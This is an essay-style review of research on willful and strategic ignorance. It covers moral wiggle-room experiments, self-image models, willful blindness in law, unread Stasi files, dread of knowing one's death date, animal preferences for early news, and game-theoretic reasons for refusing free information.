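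Vu and colleagues also tested whether people avoid the information to excuse a selfish choice. If they do, those who choose to look should be more generous than people who receive the information automatically. If they skip it only because they are lazy or distracted, the two groups should be about equally generous. Those who chose to look were more generous by 7 points, according to Medical Xpress (2023).

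This counts against laziness as the whole explanation, but it doesn't establish that people want an excuse. People who would be selfish anyway have no reason to look either, and their absence would also make those who look more generous on average. However, a rough calculation, which assumes that looking does not itself make people more generous, suggests that such people are a minority of those who avoid the information. If the 60 percent who look are 7 points more generous than average, the 40 percent who don't must be about 10 points less generous than average. In Dana and colleagues' experiment, more than 60 percent of the people who did not click would then have chosen B if they had known.

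Results differ widely between experiments. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) compared 14 published studies that used the original game. The share of people who stayed ignorant ranged from 16 to 73 percent, with a median of 44 percent, the same as in the first experiment. Some of the variation makes sense, since people avoid the information less when it is cheaper to get or when being fair costs them less, and more when they are short of time.

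Other differences have no good explanation yet. Asking people to guess how many others stayed ignorant greatly reduced ignorance in one study, while trying to arouse empathy made no difference in two others. Grossman and Hua also list experiments that found no effect, some conducted in Norway, some using charitable donations and some using trust games. Lind and colleagues ran an experiment that closely followed the original. According to its entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of experiments, 78 percent of choosers revealed the payoffs, and choosers overall were not clearly more likely to choose selfishly than people who knew the payoffs from the start. Because the behavior depends so much on the details of the experiment, it is unlikely to be a fixed trait of the people who show it.

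### Ignorance and self-image

The stranger never learns whether the chooser clicked, so if the chooser wants an excuse, it must be mainly for herself. It's not obvious why such an excuse would convince her, since she knows that she chose not to look. Grossman and van der Weele (2013), in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas*, modeled how it could. They assume that a person can't reliably observe her own motives and judges them by her actions, much as an outsider would. One way to picture this is that she will later remember what she did but not why.

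In the model, a person's utility is

$$a(\theta W - c) - kI + \mu\,E(\theta \mid \text{what she knew and did}).$$

Here $a$ is 1 if she makes the sacrifice and 0 if she doesn't, $c$ is what the sacrifice costs her, and $W$ is what the other person gains. Her generosity, $\theta$, is how much she values each dollar the other person gets. If she looks, $I$ is 1 and she pays $k$ for the information, which is zero when the click is free. The last term is how much she cares about her self-image, $\mu$, times the self-image itself, which is the average generosity of everyone who would have known the same things and acted the same way.

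For example, suppose a third of people are selfish and care about neither strangers nor their self-image. Another third are lukewarm and value a stranger's dollar at 20 cents, and the rest are generous and value it at 40 cents. Let $\mu$ be 0.8, so an image of 40 cents is worth 32 cents.

A lukewarm woman who knows that her interests conflict with the stranger's chooses option B. It costs her a dollar, and she values the stranger's extra $4 at 80 cents, so she loses 20 cents. But because lukewarm and generous people both choose B, it also gives her an image of 30 cents, which is worth 24 cents to her. Only selfish people choose A, so choosing it would give her an image of zero. B therefore leaves her 4 cents ahead.

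When the stranger's payoffs are hidden, generous people look at them so that they can help, and selfish people look out of curiosity, since they have no image to protect. The table shows the value in cents of each of the lukewarm woman's options, relative to taking the $6 and having an image of zero.

| | Interests conflict | Interests agree | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, and choose B if interests conflict | −20 + 32 = 12 | 16 | 14 |
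| Look, and take the $6 regardless | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| Don't look, and take the $6 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

If a lukewarm person looks, finds a conflict and takes the $6 anyway, she can no longer think well of herself, because only selfish people do that. If she chooses B instead, she acts as only generous people do, which gives her an excellent self-image but costs her a dollar. If she doesn't look, she acts as other lukewarm people do, which gives her a mediocre self-image but costs her nothing, so she stays ignorant.

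Hiding the payoffs doubles selfish choices when interests conflict, as it did in the real experiment. Here they rise from a third of people to two thirds. The woman can truthfully tell herself that she would have chosen B if she had looked, because 12 is more than 0. She avoids looking because she would then feel obliged to pay.

The excuse works only if selfish people click. If they didn't, they would share the lukewarm woman's ignorance and damage her image, and she would do better to look. Grossman and van der Weele also find that the model allows a second pattern, in which staying ignorant looks so bad that nobody with a conscience does it when information is easy to get. The theory doesn't predict which pattern will arise in a given group. This might be one reason rates vary so much between experiments, though nobody seems to have tested it. *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel,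 2025) reviews the wider economic literature on how people process information in ways that protect valued beliefs about themselves.

### Looking after choosing, and paying not to look

Grossman and van der Weele tested their model in two experiments. In the first, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, some choosers could reveal the version before deciding, as usual. Others had to state what they would do in each version before they could reveal which one they were playing, so the information could no longer change their choices. People who want information only for its uses should look more often in the first group. Instead, 54 percent of the first group stayed ignorant, compared with 26 percent of the second. Many people seem to have been curious about the version as long as knowing it could not put them under an obligation.

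The difference could also arise because writing down a choice for each version makes people think about what the stranger gets in each, which may make them more interested in the answer.

In the second experiment, in Frankfurt, choosers had to click one button to reveal the payoffs or another to leave them hidden. In one group, leaving them hidden cost €0.50. Four of the 33 people in that group, about 12 percent, paid it, but with so small a sample the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 28 percent. Neither laziness nor a lack of interest in the stranger would lead anyone to pay to keep the payoffs hidden, although confusion might.

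Of the eleven participants who stayed ignorant when it was free, three said they wanted to avoid a bad conscience, and two said they wanted to avoid having to be nice. Three other participants looked, found a conflict, took the larger payment, and then falsely told the researchers they had not known. Their lie suggests they also cared what the researchers thought of them.

### How much is inattention?

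People who skip a button may simply not have thought about it. In *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, Exley and Kessler (2023) tried to measure how many people avoid the information to protect their image. In six studies with 6,421 participants, they compared the original game with one in which the chooser's own payment went to another stranger. A chooser who looks in the changed game never has to give up money to be fair, so she has no selfish choice to excuse. If people avoid the information only to protect their image, hardly anyone should avoid it in that game.

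Between 41 and 56 percent still avoided the information, compared with 62 to 73 percent in the original game. By this measure, concern for their image accounted for only 14 to 34 percent of avoidance. The two highest shares came from the two studies that paid around $6, and the lower ones from studies that paid about a tenth as much, so people may use the excuse more when they have more to gain. Exley and Kessler warn against reading much into the exact percentages.

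In another version, the chooser received both payments herself. A person who looked and chose the better option could expect about $1.05, while a person who took option A without looking could expect 90 cents. Yet 55 percent didn't look. They gained nothing by not knowing and gave up 15 cents on average, so they were probably careless, confused or in a hurry. This is not information avoidance as defined earlier, because nothing suggests that they would have turned the information down if they had thought about it.

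The design of the screen had a large effect on avoidance. In the usual version, people can take A, take B or reveal the payoffs first, and they see all three options together. When Exley and Kessler made people decide whether to reveal the payoffs before they could choose A or B, avoidance in the original game fell from 65 to 21 percent. Requiring a decision had a similar effect in games where nobody needed an excuse, so much of the drop probably came from making people notice the reveal button and consider it, rather than from making an excuse less convincing.

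Grossman and Hua report similar effects elsewhere. In a 2014 experiment by Grossman, people most often stayed ignorant of the payoffs when that was the default, less often when they had to choose either way, and least often when the default was to see them. Putting the two decisions on separate screens reduced ignorance substantially in one experiment but made almost no difference in another.

Inattention can't be the whole explanation, though. Grossman and Hua point out that when ignorance is the default but no longer excuses a selfish choice, people readily click to get the information. In Larson and Capra's replication, 53 percent stayed ignorant even though they had to choose actively, and some people in Frankfurt paid to stay ignorant. In Exley and Kessler's studies, people avoided the information 9 to 21 percentage points more often when they had a selfish choice to excuse. So perhaps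 one or two people in ten avoid the information to have an excuse, in experiments where four to seven in ten don't get it.

### Meat and other everyday choices

Shoppers who want to know whom a purchase harms usually have to ask or read about it. Grossman and van der Weele cite research by Ehrich and Irwin, who found that consumers were reluctant to ask about the ethical attributes of products but used this information when they received it anyway.

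*Willful Ignorance and Moral Behavior* (Epperson and Gerster, 2026) reports on a laboratory experiment and a study in university canteens. In both settings, willful ignorance about farming practices led people to eat more meat from intensive farms. People who preferred to avoid free evidence about the farms responded especially strongly when they saw it. They therefore cared at least somewhat about the animals, and they may have avoided the evidence because they expected it to affect them. Similarly, the lukewarm woman in the example prefers not to learn something because she would act on it.

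However, informing people once did not change their habits for long. Their response had disappeared within two weeks, perhaps because they forgot what they had seen or found a new way to be comfortable with their usual meals.

If people avoid the facts about meat in order to enjoy it, eating meat should make them avoid those facts more. Droz and colleagues tested this in *Appetite for Ignorance* (2025). Grossman and Hua describe the results as mixed and note that small details of the study's design can change the conclusion. So it is unclear whether eating meat causes people to avoid information about its harms. People who already dislike such information may just be more likely to keep eating meat.

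Researchers disagree about how to get people to learn whom their choices harm. Grossman and van der Weele suggest making the information harder to avoid and using moral appeals or codes of conduct to make people care more about their self-image. Linh Vu, who led the meta-analysis, worries that moralizing threatens people's self-image and gives them more reason to avoid the information. Vu would rather make the ethical option the default, but says the danger of moralizing needs more systematic testing.

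Other people, such as journalists and campaigners, can also tell someone unwelcome facts. In experiments that Grossman and Hua review, most third parties who could inform a chooser followed their own view of whether she should know, while some went along with her wish not to know. When choosers could pick their adviser, those who disliked the information looked for advisers who would withhold it. As a result, the advisers did little to reduce ignorance or make choosers more generous.

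### Willful blindness in law

Other people often accept ignorance as a partial excuse. In Frankfurt, the strangers judged a chooser who took the larger payment without looking to be more social than one who took it knowing the harm. Grossman and van der Weele also cite a bargaining experiment in which responders were less likely to reject an unequal offer if the proposer had chosen not to learn the responder's payoff.

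Criminal law is stricter, because the doctrine of willful blindness treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Many crimes require that the defendant knew some fact, such as that a package contained drugs. Under the doctrine, a courier who takes care never to open the package can still be convicted. British courts adopted the principle in the 1860s, and American courts followed later in the century.

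The best-known American case is United States v. Jewell, which a federal appeals court decided in 1976. Jewell had driven a car from Mexico into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. He knew about the compartment but said he did not know what was in it. The court upheld his conviction. It held that a person can count as knowing a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it is true and deliberately avoid confirming it.

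In Global-Tech v. SEB, a 2011 patent case about a copied deep fryer, the Supreme Court set out two basic requirements for willful blindness. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The company that copied the fryer had asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Court found that this was willful blindness, and said that recklessness or negligence would not have been enough.

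Few of the people who skipped the button would meet this test, because they thought the chance of harming the stranger was only 50 percent and they merely failed to act. The second requirement also protects the merely inattentive, who seem to be the majority in Exley and Kessler's studies.

The doctrine removes the advantage of staying ignorant. In the example of the lukewarm woman, suppose everyone judged a person who refused to look as harshly as one who looked and chose selfishly. Staying ignorant would then be worth 0 to her instead of 16, so she would look, which is worth 14. At their trial, executives of the energy company Enron pleaded ignorance of any fraud, though they had told the company's lawyers not to look into its accounting. The judge applied the same principle, telling jurors that they could infer knowledge if a defendant had "deliberately closed his eyes to what would otherwise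 have been obvious to him".

### Which of the chooser's goals the knowledge would have served

The generous chooser wants the stranger to do well, and clicking would have helped her do that. If she misses the button because she is in a hurry, she loses something worth 30 cents to her. The information is useless to the selfish chooser, who takes the $6 either way.

The lukewarm woman also cares about the stranger, but not enough to give up a dollar. Self-image aside, she would take the $6 in either version, so the information has no instrumental value for her goals about money, whether hers or the stranger's. It could improve only her opinion of herself, and only if she gave up a dollar. The stranger would benefit much more from her looking, since he would get $5 instead of $1 whenever their interests conflicted.

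In this example, ignorance doesn't make her worse at getting what she wants. The click costs no money, but it changes what her choice will reveal to her about herself. That violates the first of Skyrms's conditions for Good's theorem, that merely knowing something must not make a person better or worse off. Some people instead avoid information about their own payoffs so that they will stay generous, but Grossman and Hua find such cases rare and fragile.

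The same knowledge may also serve one of a person's goals and threaten another. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that he had not asked about the extermination camps "from fear of discovering something which might have made me turn from my course". His account is self-serving, and later evidence suggests that he knew much more than he admitted. But the motive he describes makes sense only if the information could have changed what he did.

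## Information that changes few decisions: unread Stasi files, dates of death and early news

Speer's stated reason for not asking depended on what he might have done with the answer. When an answer could change little or nothing, a person who refuses it or pays for it must have another reason, most obviously how it feels to know. Pure cases are rare outside laboratories because almost any fact could affect some decision. East Germany's secret police files come fairly close, since they record events from before 1990 that nobody can undo.

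### Unread Stasi files

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and 200,000 informants by 1989, and many informants reported on people they knew. After reunification, the German parliament opened the archive, and people can apply to read the files on themselves.

In *Why people choose deliberate ignorance in times of societal transformation*, Hertwig and Ellerbrock (2022) estimated how many people had not applied to see their Stasi files. They used a representative survey of 2,317 people who had lived in East Germany and were at least 25 when the Berlin Wall fell. Of these, 973 thought the Stasi might have kept a file on them, but only 28 percent of that group had applied to see it. If everyone who suspected there was a file on them had applied, the archive would have received about 5.25 million applications, but by the end of 2020 it had received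 2.17 million.

Not everyone who hasn't applied is avoiding the file. The 973 include people who thought only that a file "perhaps" existed, and some of them may not have cared enough to find out. The effort of applying probably explains less, since Hertwig and Ellerbrock consider the application simpler than the one for a passport, and people can send it by mail or online.

The researchers surveyed 134 volunteers who believed they had a file, asking why they had not applied to read it. Participants typically chose about five of 15 reasons. The most common, chosen by 78 percent, was that the information no longer mattered to their lives. Fifty-eight percent worried that a colleague had informed on them, and almost as many worried about a friend or relative. Forty-four percent thought reading the file might make it harder to trust others. Forty percent mentioned the bureaucracy, 39 percent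 thought they already knew what was in the file, and 29 percent doubted its accuracy.

Of the 105 people who called their file irrelevant, 104 also gave other reasons for not reading it, and 73 said that someone close to them might have worked for the Stasi. In longer interviews with another 22 people, one man argued that the file could not change the past, but he also said that knowing who had informed "can haunt you for a lifetime". Another man had filled out the application more than once without sending it. He blamed the paperwork, then added that he did not want to read who had betrayed him.

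The files can still affect some decisions, and 28 percent of those surveyed left theirs unread partly to avoid difficult ones. One woman suspected her sister, and if the file confirmed it, she would have to decide whether to confront her. Similarly, a chooser in the moral wiggle room experiments who clicks the button may have to decide whether to give up a dollar.

Other people declined for political reasons. Twenty-two percent of those surveyed said they had not read their file because they were loyal citizens of East Germany. One interviewee thought the file belonged to him and refused to ask the reunified state for permission to see it. Since he objected to asking, we can infer little from his refusal about whether he minded knowing what the file contained.

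Some people badly wanted the same kind of knowledge. Roland Jahn, who later ran the archive, learned from his file that a tutor's report had led his university to expel him. He also learned that his lawyer, whom he considered a friend, had been an informant while Jahn was in prison. He could not reverse any of this, but he said knowing it helped him "to retrieve the life that had been stolen from me".

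The interviews don't fit models in which people weigh all the possible answers. Someone who is unsure whether her sister informed on her must think the file might clear her sister. Yet none of the interviewees who suspected someone mentioned this. But the researchers interviewed only people who had not applied to read their files, and anyone who hoped to clear a friend may have applied long ago. The interviewees were also volunteers, and none reported severe persecution, such as imprisonment. People who suffered more may have had stronger reasons to read their files.

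### Dates of death and Christmas presents

Hertwig and Ellerbrock suggest that their interviewees were trying to avoid the result they would regret most. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero (2017), in *Cassandra's Regret*, had developed this idea into a theory of why people decline both bad and good news. Cassandra was the Trojan princess who foresaw her own death but could not prevent it. A survey company asked 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain ten questions. The samples matched each country's population by age, gender, region and size of town. The table gives the percentage who did not want to know.

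| Would you want to know ... | Germany | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| when your partner will die? | 89.5 | 90.5 |
| what your partner will die of? | 90.4 | 88.9 |
| when you will die? | 87.7 | 85.4 |
| what you will die of? | 87.3 | 84.0 |
| whether your new marriage will end in divorce? | 86.5 | 85.8 |
| the result of a soccer match you are watching on video? | 76.9 | 70.4 |
| what you are getting for Christmas? | 59.6 | 69.2 |
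| whether there is life after death? | 56.9 | 44.6 |
| whether a sapphire you bought abroad is genuine? | 48.6 | 54.3 |
| the sex of your child before birth? | 40.3 | 34.7 |

Only about 1 percent of participants wanted to know the answer to every question.

Some of the answers would be much more useful than others. A date of death would help people decide how much to save and when to be with a dying partner, so those who refuse it would give up a lot. Someone who doesn't want to hear about a Christmas present early gives up almost nothing, because they want to find out eventually and are only waiting to enjoy the surprise. The sapphire question is a poor test of avoidance because having the stone tested would cost €50 and the buyer could not return it.

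Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero explain the refusals as follows:

1. For each possible answer $j$, a person imagines how much better or worse off she would be for knowing it than for staying ignorant. Call this $v_j$. It combines the benefits of knowing, such as better planning, with the costs, such as dread or a spoiled surprise.
2. For each answer, she imagines how much she would regret having asked, or not having asked. The regret is the difference between what she would get and what the better choice would have given her.
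3. She makes the choice whose worst possible regret is smaller.

Their example is a 50-year-old who could learn when she will die.

| | Early death | Average lifespan | Long life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of knowing ($v_j$) | −50 | 0 | 20 |
| Regret if she asks | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Regret if she doesn't ask | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Asking could cause her 50 units of regret and not asking at most 20, so she avoids the worst regret by not asking. This rule ignores how likely each answer is. Suppose she has a 10 percent chance of an early death and a 50 percent chance of a long life. Knowing would then be worth −5 + 10 = 5 units on average, so someone with the same feelings who maximized expected utility would ask. She would still refuse, even if an early death were extremely unlikely. A person who thinks this way might well overlook the possibility that a Stasi file could clear her sister.

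Like Kőszegi's model of the anxious patient, the theory assumes that knowing can hurt. It changes only how the person weighs the possible answers, and doesn't explain why learning of an early death is worth −50.

Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero tested the regret theory indirectly, without measuring how much regret people expected. They reasoned that people who fear regret should also avoid gambles and buy more insurance. On all ten questions, people who avoided risk when they could win money were more likely to prefer ignorance than people who sought risk, with an average difference of 4 percentage points. People with optional insurance were more likely to prefer ignorance in 33 of 40 comparisons. The theory also predicts that people will be less inclined to want to know about an event as it approaches. The share who did not want to know when their partner would die was 87 percent among people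 aged 18 to 35 and 92 percent among those over 50.

These differences are small, and regret isn't needed to explain them. If bad news hurts people more than equally good news pleases them, as in Kőszegi's model, that alone might make them dislike gambles and prefer not to know. Older people may also differ from younger ones in ways unrelated to how close they are to death.

Nobody could have told the participants when they would die, so the high percentages who said they would not want to know are hard to interpret. In the herpes experiment, people's choices often differed from what they said about wanting to know.

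Only the survey question about an unborn child's sex can be compared closely with real decisions. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero cite a Boston study in which researchers asked 1,340 women and their partners, just before an ultrasound scan, whether they wanted to know the sex. Forty-two percent did not, close to the 40 percent of Germans who said the same in the survey. In a Dutch study, 45 percent of women who already had a child said they had chosen not to know its sex before the birth. These results suggest that people answer honestly about pleasant surprises, but they may not be able to predict what they would do if offered their date of death. The closest real offer is probably the test for Huntington disease, which most people at risk decline.

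### Hints about intelligence and looks

Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, studied news that people care about even when they have little use for it. Participants either took an IQ test or had other participants rate their looks. They then received private hints about their results and could choose whether to see them in full. According to Golman and colleagues, people whose hints were worse than they had expected were less likely to choose the full result, and some paid to avoid it.

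Eil and Rao also ran a neutral version, in which the hints had nothing to do with intelligence or looks. People were then just as likely to want the answer after bad hints as after good ones. The aversion therefore seems to depend on what the news is about, and not on a general dislike of being told that a number is low. One weakness is that the hints reflected real results, so people with bad hints had usually done worse and may have differed from the others in ways besides the hints they received.

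Eil and Rao's participants became less willing to find out once they had reason to expect bad news, as investors do when they hear that the market has fallen. Eliaz and Spiegler think the usual models of anticipatory feelings can't explain this pattern.

After good hints, the participants changed their beliefs roughly as Bayes's theorem requires, but after bad ones their beliefs changed much less predictably and did not properly reflect how strong the hints were. Golman and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Mobius and colleagues, in which people changed their beliefs about their own ability more after good news than after bad. This may be one reason to stop at a hint, since a person can dismiss a bad hint as bad luck more easily than she can explain away her actual score.

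Later studies found that some people avoid such comparisons, but not always for the same reason. Castegnetti and Rury asked students in an introductory economics class what they would pay to learn, or not to learn, their rank on a midterm exam. Ten percent would pay not to learn it. Students' beliefs about how well they had done did not predict what they would pay, so fear of a bad result doesn't seem to explain this avoidance.

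Lim (2025) offered 793 workers information about their peers before or after a task. Fifteen percent strictly preferred not to have it beforehand, because they found it stressful. The information did not make these workers more productive, so they seem to have lost nothing by refusing it. Others didn't care, or wanted the information because they liked to compete or hoped to learn from it.

### Paying for an answer that changes nothing

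People also pay for information they can't use. *Paying for confidence* (Eliaz and Schotter, 2010) reports an experiment in which participants could win $20 by choosing which of two boxes held the prize. Box A was certain to hold it in one version of the game and had a 60 percent chance of holding it in the other. Participants didn't know which version they were playing, but could pay 50 cents to find out before they chose. Box A was the better choice in both versions, so finding out could not help them win, but 18 of 23 participants paid.

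Some of them may not have realized that the answer was useless. Eliaz and Schotter therefore asked a second group to say first which box they would choose in each version. In this group, 11 of 21 paid. The lower share suggests that some people in the first group were confused, although with so few participants the difference could be due to chance.

A third group chose a box before they could buy the answer, and only one of 21 paid. If people had simply been curious about which version they were playing, many in this group should have paid too. Eliaz and Schotter conclude that people want to feel confident at the moment they decide. In their model, a person who thinks she will win with probability $\theta$ when she makes her choice gets satisfaction of

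$$\theta + v(\theta),$$

where $v$ is the pleasure of being confident and rises more and more steeply as she approaches certainty. For example, let $v(\theta)$ be $\theta^2$, and suppose the two versions are equally likely. If she doesn't find out, her chance of winning is 0.8 and her satisfaction is 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44. If she finds out, it is either 1 + 1 = 2 or 0.6 + 0.36 = 0.96, which averages 1.48. She still wins 80 percent of the time, but she is willing to pay a little to know.

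Kőszegi's anxious patient has a curve that bends the other way, so she would pay to avoid the same kind of answer. A single formula can therefore describe both people, but it doesn't explain why their feelings follow different curves.

Timing had the opposite effect in Grossman and van der Weele's experiment, where looking before choosing could have made people feel obliged to give up money. With the boxes, people had no such obligation, and buying the answer cost 50 cents.

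Eliaz and Schotter also tried a game with three versions, in which people could pay to learn whether a particular version was the true one. Most of those who paid asked about the version with the lowest chance of winning. They wanted to rule out the bad news, while many of Eil and Rao's participants avoided it. This might be because news of low intelligence is harder to dismiss than the worst news about the boxes, which was mild because box A was still more likely than not to hold the prize.

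### Early news in monkeys and pigeons

Animals also seek news they can't use. In *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Signal Preference for Advance Information about Upcoming Rewards* (2009), Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka let two macaque monkeys choose between two colored targets. Both targets gave the same chance of a large drink of water rather than a small one a few seconds later. A symbol appeared after either choice, but it showed which drink was coming only if the monkey had chosen one particular target. Both monkeys learned to prefer that target, though it got them no more water.

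The researchers also recorded from dopamine neurons in the midbrain. These cells become more active when an animal learns that it will get more food or water than it expected, and less active when it learns that it will get less. They also responded more strongly to the target that was followed by information than to the one that wasn't. In 2011, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka reported related signals in the lateral habenula, a small region that responds when rewards are worse than expected. Some cells there also responded when a monkey unexpectedly got information or missed out on it.

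In 2015, Tommy Blanchard, Benjamin Hayden and Bromberg-Martin offered monkeys gambles with different amounts of water, some of which came with early news of the result. The monkeys often accepted less water to find out sooner. *To know or not to know?*, a 2024 review of research on animals, adds that monkeys want the news more when the outcome is more uncertain and when the news comes earlier.

Pigeons can lose much more this way. In a 2010 experiment by Jessica Stagner and Thomas Zentall, one option gave pigeons food 20 percent of the time, and a colored light signaled at once whether food was coming. The other option gave them food 50 percent of the time, but its lights did not signal whether food was coming. The pigeons strongly preferred the first option, even though it gave them less than half as much food.

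The pigeons may not have wanted to know anything. The light that always came before food may have become attractive in itself, while the light that meant no food did little to put them off. If so, they were choosing a chance to see the food light. A similar explanation could apply to the monkeys, since half of their news was good.

Good news may also be attractive because it gives an animal or person longer to look forward to a reward. *The value of what's to come*, a 2020 brain-imaging study, found evidence for this in people. While participants waited for a reward, activity in part of the prefrontal cortex tracked a mathematical model's prediction of how much they enjoyed anticipating it, separately from the reward's expected value. When advance news arrived, activity in the midbrain's dopamine regions tracked the change in that predicted enjoyment. If people seek early news mainly to enjoy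 the anticipation, they should want it less when it may be bad.

### News of losses and punishments

Charpentier, Bromberg-Martin and Sharot tested this in *Valuation of knowledge and ignorance in mesolimbic reward circuitry* (2018). Participants in a brain scanner saw a series of lotteries with varying odds. In some they could win money, and in others they could lose it. For each lottery, participants indicated whether they wanted to learn the outcome. Their answer could not affect whether they won or lost.

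People chose to know more often when the news was likely to be good than when it was likely to be bad, and they were willing to pay for knowledge in the first case and for ignorance in the second. The dopamine regions responded to a chance to learn about gains as if it were valuable, but not to a chance to learn about losses. The orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes that helps people compare options, responded more to a chance to learn than to ignorance, whether the news was likely to be good or bad. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that people generally prefer to know, and that the expected content of the news can strengthen or weaken this preference.

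Brain activity of this kind doesn't explain where the preference came from. Early news is often useful in ordinary life, so people and animals may have evolved or learned to like it even when they can't use it. But someone can enjoy news without using it to plan, just as people enjoy sweet food without thinking about calories. Participants who paid to learn about a lottery couldn't use the answer, and neither could those who paid not to learn, so Bostrom's assumption that knowledge has no final value fails for both groups. Curiosity in people and animals is therefore weak evidence for his prediction about capable agents, because he expects them to want knowledge as a means to other goals.

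Wanting to know about good things also doesn't guarantee wanting to know about bad ones. In a 2021 study, Ahmad Jezzini, Bromberg-Martin and colleagues let two monkeys learn early whether they would get a reward or an unpleasant puff of air in the face. Both monkeys wanted early news of rewards. One also wanted to know whether the puff was coming, but the other preferred not to know. The researchers found some cells in the prefrontal cortex that responded mainly to the prospect of news about rewards and others that responded mainly to the prospect of news about punishments. In one area, other cells combined both signals, and their activity tracked how much the monkey wanted the news overall.

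## When an agent without feelings should refuse free information

The monkey that preferred not to know about the air puff seems to have disliked the news itself, as did the people who paid not to hear about their losses. An agent that takes neither pleasure nor pain in its beliefs values information only for its uses. By Good's theorem, such an agent should never refuse free evidence, provided certain assumptions hold about what it will do afterwards, how others will respond, what counts as an observation and how observing affects the world. If one of these assumptions fails, the agent may achieve its own goals better by not looking.

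### A later self that gives in to temptation

Good's theorem assumes that the agent will choose well after getting the information. A person who expects to give in to temptation can't rely on that. *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Carrillo and Mariotti, 2000) models someone who can enjoy something now that will harm her later. She doesn't know how great the harm is, but she can find out for free.

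Suppose a woman expects someone to offer her cigarettes at a party tomorrow. Smoking would give her 10 units of pleasure. As far as she knows, the lasting harm is equally likely to be 14 or 34 units, which averages 24. She gives anything that happens later half the weight of what happens now. At the party, the pleasure will be immediate and the harm will come later, so she will smoke if she expects the harm to be less than 20. Tonight, both are in the future and she discounts them equally, so she thinks smoking is worthwhile only if the harm is less than 10. Both possible figures are higher than that, so she wants her later self to abstain.

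A friend who knows the true figure offers to tell her tonight. The table shows how she now expects each choice to turn out.

| | Harm is 14 | Harm is 34 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| She doesn't find out | abstains: 0 | abstains: 0 | 0 |
| She finds out | smokes: 10 − 14 = −4 | abstains: 0 | −2 |

Fear of the unknown harm keeps her from smoking, and she would lose that fear if she learned that smoking is safer than she thought. The lower figure for the harm is small enough to tempt her but too large for smoking to be worth it. If the lower figure were 4, she would be right to smoke at that level of harm, and finding out would help her.

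Her present beliefs also matter. If she were already 80 percent sure that the harm was 14, she would expect a harm of 18, smoke, and lose 8 units on average. Finding out the true harm would reduce the average loss to 3.2, because she would abstain if it turned out to be 34. So she wants to learn more when she would otherwise smoke, and wants to stop learning when she expects enough harm to abstain. In Carrillo and Mariotti's model, a person who can keep gathering free evidence may stop for this reason before she knows the truth.

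Refusing the answer helps her only if she doesn't learn it later. At the party she would want to ask, because the answer might justify a cigarette, and she would then value the answer at 1.5 units. In Carrillo and Mariotti's model, each day's self wants to restrain later selves, which can keep all of them from asking. If she could commit to not smoking, she could safely hear the answer.

Nothing in the example makes a belief pleasant or painful. *Self-Knowledge and Self-Regulation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2001) makes the same distinction about self-confidence. A person may value a high opinion of herself because it feels good, or because it stops her from giving up on hard projects too early. Both motives can lead her to avoid bad news about her ability. But when talent can replace effort, as in a pass-fail exam, a student who wants to keep herself working should avoid *good* news, because it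 would tempt her to study less, while a student who only wants to feel good should welcome it.

An experiment by Huck, Szech and Wenner suggests that ignorance can help people stay motivated. Participants did tedious tasks for either €1 or €0.10 each, and could find out their rate before they started. About 32 percent chose not to. They did as well as people who knew they had the high rate, and better than those who knew they had the low one. They may have been harder workers to begin with, but many said they had wanted to avoid being discouraged by low pay or pressured by high pay.

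This makes some refusals that look like dread harder to interpret. In *Breakdown of Will and the Value of Information* (Kuehn and Wambach), people turn down free genetic tests because news of a serious illness could destroy the strategies they use against their own impatience. *Procrastination and Learning about Self-Control* (Christensen and Murooka, 2019) shows that even without such a strategy, someone with shifting preferences may keep putting off a useful and free chance to learn about her own self-control.

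Ignorance can also make it easier to give in to temptation. In *Strategic self-ignorance*, 58 percent of participants ignored free information about the calories in a restaurant-style meal, and those at risk then ate significantly more. The paper attributes this to a wish to avoid guilt, so the ignorance resembles the excuses people make for harming others. An agent without guilt would not need such an excuse, and an agent whose preferences stayed the same over time would not need ignorance for self-control.

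### Other agents who know what one knows

Good's theorem also assumes that looking at the information doesn't change the facts that determine the outcome. This assumption can fail when the outcome depends on what other agents do, because they may act differently if they know that someone has looked.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1950s that weakness can be an advantage in bargaining. Ignorance is one such weakness, since a threat can't influence someone who never learns of it. Bostrom (2009), in *Information Hazards*, gives the example of blackmail, which can't begin until the target hears that the blackmailer has damaging information about her. He also describes the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who wears a blindfold can't tell when to swerve. If the other driver sees the blindfold and is rational, he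 will swerve.

A player can be worse off for being informed even when nobody makes a threat. Wheeler shows this in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* with a game devised by the economist Martin Osborne. In the version below, a woman can deal fairly with a partner or try one of two tricks. There are two equally likely states of the world, and a different trick works in each. The partner chooses at the same time whether to trust her or play safe. Each cell shows her payoff and then the partner's.

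| | Partner trusts her | Partner plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| She deals fairly | 2, 2 | 0.5, 1 |
| She tries the trick that works | 3, 0 | 0.75, 1 |
| She tries the trick that fails | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

If neither she nor her partner knows the state, a trick is worth only 1.5 to her on average when he trusts her, so she deals fairly. He can predict this, so he trusts her, and both get 2. If she learns the state and he knows that she has, he expects her to use the trick that works, so he plays safe and she gets 0.75. She would therefore give up to 1.25 to remain ignorant. The harm comes from his knowing that she is informed, because if she could look without his knowing, he would still trust her and she would get 3.

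Looking can also make someone lose a partner's trust, even when she isn't planning to deceive them. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) models why people trust those who cooperate without checking how much they would have to sacrifice. Not checking shows that they won't be tempted to back out if the sacrifice is large.

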